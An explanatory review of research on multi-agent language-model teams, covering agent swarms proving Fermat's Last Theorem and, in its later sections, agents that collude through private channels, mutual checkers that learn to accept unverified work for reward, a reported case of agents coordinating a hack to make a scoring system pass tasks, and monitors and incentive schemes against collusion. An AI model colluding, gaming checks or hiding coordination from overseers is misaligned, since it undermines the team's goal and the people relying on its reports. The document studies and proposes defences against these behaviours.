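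iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the run unfolded. Within ten minutes, the lead had created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It divided the 60 statements the team had to prove among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The lead then postponed 47 that the helpers considered too difficult for the available time and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.

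The team had started with central assignment, but when it returned to the harder statements, the helpers increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for the lead, which was much closer to working from a shared board. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 helpers split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished it after 28.4 hours.

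The second team had important advantages besides its size and model. Its list of 60 statements included 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, so people had already made the first and perhaps most important division of the work. It also started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The savings in time and tokens therefore don't measure the benefit of more agents.

Other large teams have built software. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

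### Checkable goals, stronger models or tighter direction

These teams succeeded partly because a machine could check their work. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so an agent that invents a result cannot mislead the others for long, and agents can use a partner's theorem without re-deriving it. This addresses two of the four stages at which pairs failed on the puzzles. A compiler provides some of the same protection. For long-running scientific work, Anthropic likewise recommends using agent teams on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success.

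Teams did much worse when they could not check the quality of their work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Every version was bad. The games did not run at a speed suited to human players, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. The agents could test whether their code ran, but not whether the game was enjoyable.

A checkable goal is not enough, though. Lean could also check the work in the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, and those failed. The tasks in the information game were well defined, and o3 still withheld what its partners needed. Agents also don't always need access to the final test. Cursor asked its agents to rebuild the database program SQLite from an 835-page manual, then tested the result with millions of queries the agents did not know about. Every configuration of the new system passed all of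 them, while Cursor's older system got stuck in conflicts between its agents' edits.

Stronger models usually coordinate better. Their collaboration tax was smaller, and only the strongest groups did well on hidden-profile tasks. In the fantasy-game experiment, 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 code changes but merged few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because they kept to their own files and hardly worked together. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on shared files. In the other experiment, however, Mythos Preview found far more vulnerabilities than Opus 4.8. Coordination seems to be partly separate from a model's general ability, which would also explain why o3 did worse than o3-mini.

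Developers have started to train models to coordinate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. A newer model may therefore cooperate better because of this training rather than better reasoning. The agents in a team also don't have to use a developer's largest model. Google (2026) used teams of Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line, to solve seven open problems in mathematics and computer science.

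The evidence for tighter direction is weakest. In the fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic tried giving the agents fixed roles and appointing one as chief executive, but neither made much difference. The 1,000-agent team had a lead, but its helpers took over more of the planning as the work went on. Cursor's strict separation of planners and workers is the best evidence for tighter direction, but Cursor also changed its version control system and how it resolved conflicts.

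The successful projects also kept an up-to-date record of who was doing what and which results the others could use. Prove2Me's graph, the tables the second Fermat team made for itself, and Cursor's design documents all served this purpose. Such a record helps with the two stages that Lean does not cover, because agents can look up what they would otherwise have to ask for and can see how the pieces fit together. The switch to Prove2Me comes closest to testing this explanation, but the platform also made Lean run faster. A cleaner test would be to give the same 60 statements to two teams running the same model and let only one of them use a shared database.

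## Coalitions that pursue a second objective

The teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem succeeded because all their agents worked towards the same result. When only some components coordinate, they can benefit themselves and leave the system worse off. A *coalition* is a subset of components that coordinate their choices. It *colludes* if it uses that coordination to pursue its own objective at the expense of the system objective. Safety and Battery, two of the delivery robot's modules, colluded when they both exaggerated their values for route B.

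Collusion differs from incompetence, where agents harm the system objective without gaining anything, as when a pair gets lost in a maze. It also differs from selfishness, which needs no partner. *Even More Deception* (2026) studied single selfish players in a social deduction game where a Village team tries to identify the enemies hidden among the players. Giving one Village player an individualist objective lowered the team's win rate by 13.75% on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only a few combinations of model and role. The selfish player did not survive significantly more often.

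Several bad components are more dangerous when they share a target. Suppose three of five agents want a vote to produce a wrong answer. The right answer wins with two votes if the three each choose a different wrong answer, but loses three to two if they all choose the same one. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such groups in debates between agents and found that a shared target reduced accuracy most. Three colluding agents out of five made the final answer wrong on 28.30% of the tasks that the team otherwise got right. They could have done so every time under a majority vote, but in these debates an orchestrator model read the agents' reasons before choosing the answer.

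### Two objectives and the weight between them

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, developed a way to measure collusion in teams of language models. Their agents solve a DCOP, in which local payoffs add up to a total, so an auditor can easily calculate what a different joint action would have been worth. If Fₙ is the system objective and F_c is the coalition's objective, a member of the coalition acts as if it were maximising

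(1 − λ) Fₙ + λ F_c.

At λ = 0 the component pursues only the system objective, and at λ = 1 only the coalition's.

Suppose four agents each choose a software ticket, and we suspect A and B of colluding. The system objective is the sum of all four rewards, and the coalition's objective is the sum of A's and B's.

| Joint action | A | B | C | D | Total | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 26 | 12 |
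| A and B take the best tickets | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 16 |
| A and C clash by accident | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 22 | 10 |

With a weight of λ, the reference is worth 26 − 14λ to the coalition and taking the best tickets is worth 22 − 6λ. A and B therefore prefer to take the best tickets if λ is above 0.5.

The *overall regret* is the reference total minus the actual total. The reference can be the best possible joint action or, if nobody can compute that, what the same system does without the suspected collusion. The overall regret is 4 in both of the lower rows, but in the accidental clash A and B end up with less than in the reference, so a fall in the system objective doesn't prove collusion. The formal definition in *COLOSSEUM* requires only that a coalition's choices lower the system objective by some minimum amount, so on its own it would also cover two agents that chose badly.

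Nakamura and colleagues therefore also measure which agents lost. An agent's regret is the most it could have got by changing only its own action, minus what it got. *Coalition regret* is the average regret of the coalition's members, and *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's. Suppose that when A and B took the best tickets, C and D could each have earned 5 from a spare ticket, but A had persuaded them not to take one. C and D then have a regret of 2 each, A and B have none, and the advantage is 2. Now suppose that in the accidental clash, A and C could each have gained 2 by switching. Both pairs then have an average regret of 1, so the advantage is 0.

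Coalition advantage can also be misleading. It would still be 2 if C and D had overlooked the spare tickets without any persuasion. If there were no spare tickets and duplicate claims earned nothing, C and D could not have improved on 3 by switching alone. The advantage would then be 0, even though A and B had agreed to take the best tickets.

A coalition can also gain without visibly lowering the system objective. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually had an advantage over the others when they pursued their own reward. The overall regret was 0.04 to 0.09 on a normalised scale, about the same as for teams without a coalition.

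### Intended and observed alignment

The weight λ describes how the agents behave and is not a number they compute, so Nakamura and colleagues distinguish the weight specified in the prompts from the weight inferred from the agents' messages and actions. If the prompts give the coalition's objective no weight but the agents behave as if it has some, they call the result *unprompted collusion*. If the agents are prompted to collude but their behaviour shows almost no collusion, the collusion was only attempted.

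They infer the observed weight from coalition advantage and from a judge, GPT-5.4, which scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They do not estimate the weight as a number.

### Nineteen models and a private channel

The tests took place in three simulated workplaces. In the first, each agent claims at most one software ticket. The team earns points for finished and high-priority tickets and loses points for duplicate claims and for tickets poorly matched to an agent's skills. In the second, a hospital, departments schedule patients while another agent distributes supplies. In the third, agents schedule meetings so that as many participants as possible can attend. The agents exchange messages for several rounds before they act.

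In the main experiment, the control had one public channel for all the agents. Nakamura and colleagues then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well, without any hint that they should collude. In a further version, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The table shows how many of the nineteen models changed relative to the control:

| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
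|---|---|---|
| Higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score up by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

According to the paper's summary, most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. In the table, the advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more rising would be only about 1%.

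The average effects are also smaller than the summary suggests. The private channel alone raised the judge's score for how the agents talked by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage, which measures who gained, rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have increased it.

GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 problem instances, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But Nakamura and colleagues picked this model because it had shown a large effect in the first ten instances. The 50 appear to include those ten, which would inflate the estimate.

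Agents instructed to collude sometimes planned to do so in their messages but did not follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Two colluding agents running Kimi-K2-Instruct gained no significant advantage in the ticket environment, even when they chose before all the other agents. They did not take the better actions available to them. A monitor would have reported harm that did not happen if it had read only the messages, and would have missed the attempt if it had looked only at the actions.

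### Does avoiding duplicates count as collusion?

In the paper's sample of unprompted private talk, one agent tells another that it is claiming a high-priority task that suits its skills. It agrees that its partner should take a less demanding task and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. This conversation serves the system objective because duplicated work hurts the whole team. But in the sample from a pair instructed to collude, the agents plan to steer the heavy work towards others while one of them plays a prank on the teacher.

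The paper presents the harmless sample as unprompted collusion, but its definition of collusion requires a weight above zero, and it reports a weight of about zero in that sample. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, draw the line more sensibly. Under their benchmark, a good collusion detector should not flag private coordination with an honest motive.

Low scores on the judge's scale also don't clearly separate collusion from normal cooperation. In the simplest of its three rubrics, a score of 1 means very weak hints of collusion, and a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. An average rise of half a point may therefore reflect little more than two agents dividing up work. Three people rated 36 transcripts, and the judge matched the consensus of two raters about as well as the third rater did. But so small a sample could have missed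 a substantial difference.

Most of what the experiment found without instructions would be better called "private coordination". The private channel also gave the pair more chance to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. Giving two agents an additional public channel would help separate these effects.

### Agents that stop checking each other

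Stronger evidence that agents cause harm without being instructed to comes from experiments in which two agents check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) both use a game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). In every round, each agent completes a task and then accepts or rejects its partner's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading the complete log of that work. The log is too long to send through the channel between them, so both agents should always reject.

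In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a verdict earned 10 points if it matched whether the partner's work was correct. Agents running Qwen3.6-27B solved 87% of their tasks, so accepting without the log earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. No agent accepted without the log in the first round, but over ten rounds both agents accepted in 65.0% of cases. Agents approved faulty work in 10.5% of all verdicts.

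These pairs may not be coalitions in the full sense, because their behaviour looks more like a habit that both agents learned from the same reward than like an agreement. Each agent gets a higher reward for accepting unverified work whatever its partner does, so two agents can learn to do it separately. Cahyono studied 15 pairs for each of three models and found that five Gemini pairs, four DeepSeek pairs and no GPT-6-Luna pairs began colluding with an explicit agreement. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

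To test remedies, Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two rounds, then continued the game with one change at a time. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the following rounds:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
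| Penalty of 10 points, explained | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing an agent here means wiping its memory. Fresh agents did not collude without the reward, but they learned to collude while the reward continued. The unexplained penalty may have been too small for the agents to learn much from it. It cancelled the 10 points for accepting correct work, so agents earned nothing whether they accepted or rejected that work.

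The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faults in one agent's work, the colluding partners accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Cahyono thinks it was reasonable for the agents to start colluding, because none of them could follow the rule. It is harder to justify that they keep colluding after the reward stops.

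Luo and colleagues instead trained the model to follow the rule even when the log could not arrive. An agent with the complete log received 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it received 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, so rejecting was the better choice however often the partner was right. Adding a penalty for accepting faulty work would be less reliable. If right and wrong verdicts were otherwise worth 1 and −1, the extra penalty would have to exceed 11 at 87% accuracy and grow as the agents improved.

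After this training, both agents accepted in 1.0% of rounds instead of 65.0%, with no detectable change in how many tasks they solved. When the log did arrive, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time, almost the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject. A trained agent also mostly followed the rule with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

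Impossible tasks also played a part in a real incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of the investigation, the agents were trying to get a scoring system to pass tasks they could not solve.

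### Limiting what a coalition can gain

A designer can also make private coordination visible. Nakamura and colleagues gave a monitor access to the private channel and had it report any coalition talk to the whole team. Among GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.799 to 0.417 over 40 matched pairs of runs. However, the monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, which would include the harmless talk about avoiding duplicates. This result covers only the coalition's advantage, so it does not show whether the reports also disrupt useful coordination.

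Agents are less likely to believe colluders' false claims when they can check them against a shared record. In the meeting environment, colluding agents spread a false claim about when another agent was available. Recipients believed it in 8 of 40 cases without a reliable record of that agent's availability, and in none of 40 when they could see one. The colluders sent a similar number of false messages in both versions, so the drop came from the record.

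In the hospital, coalitions that included the supply agent achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments from the same hospital, which had fewer actions available. When a coalition tried to damage the system even if doing so harmed the coalition itself, including the supply agent raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3. It would therefore be more useful to require independent approval of supply transfers than to scrutinize every agent equally.

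Designers cannot rely on models to turn down a private advantage. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered twelve models secret tools, including a private channel, and described them as unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two always refused these offers but often accepted the same tools when they were described neutrally. The games were competitive or had mixed motives, so agents in a team with one shared objective might respond differently.

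Payments can give members a reason to leave a coalition. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose borrowing leniency for whistleblowers from the rules against human cartels. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a scheme for teams of robots. For example, if two robots would each gain 5 by colluding, but a robot that reports its partner receives 10 from the partner's deposit, each does better by reporting. To make a report, a robot must also put down a deposit, which it loses if the report is false.

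In simulated and physical tests, teams using this scheme performed about as well as teams without collusion. The argument depends on someone being able to verify the reports and on the robots maximising their own payoff, which language models do not always do.
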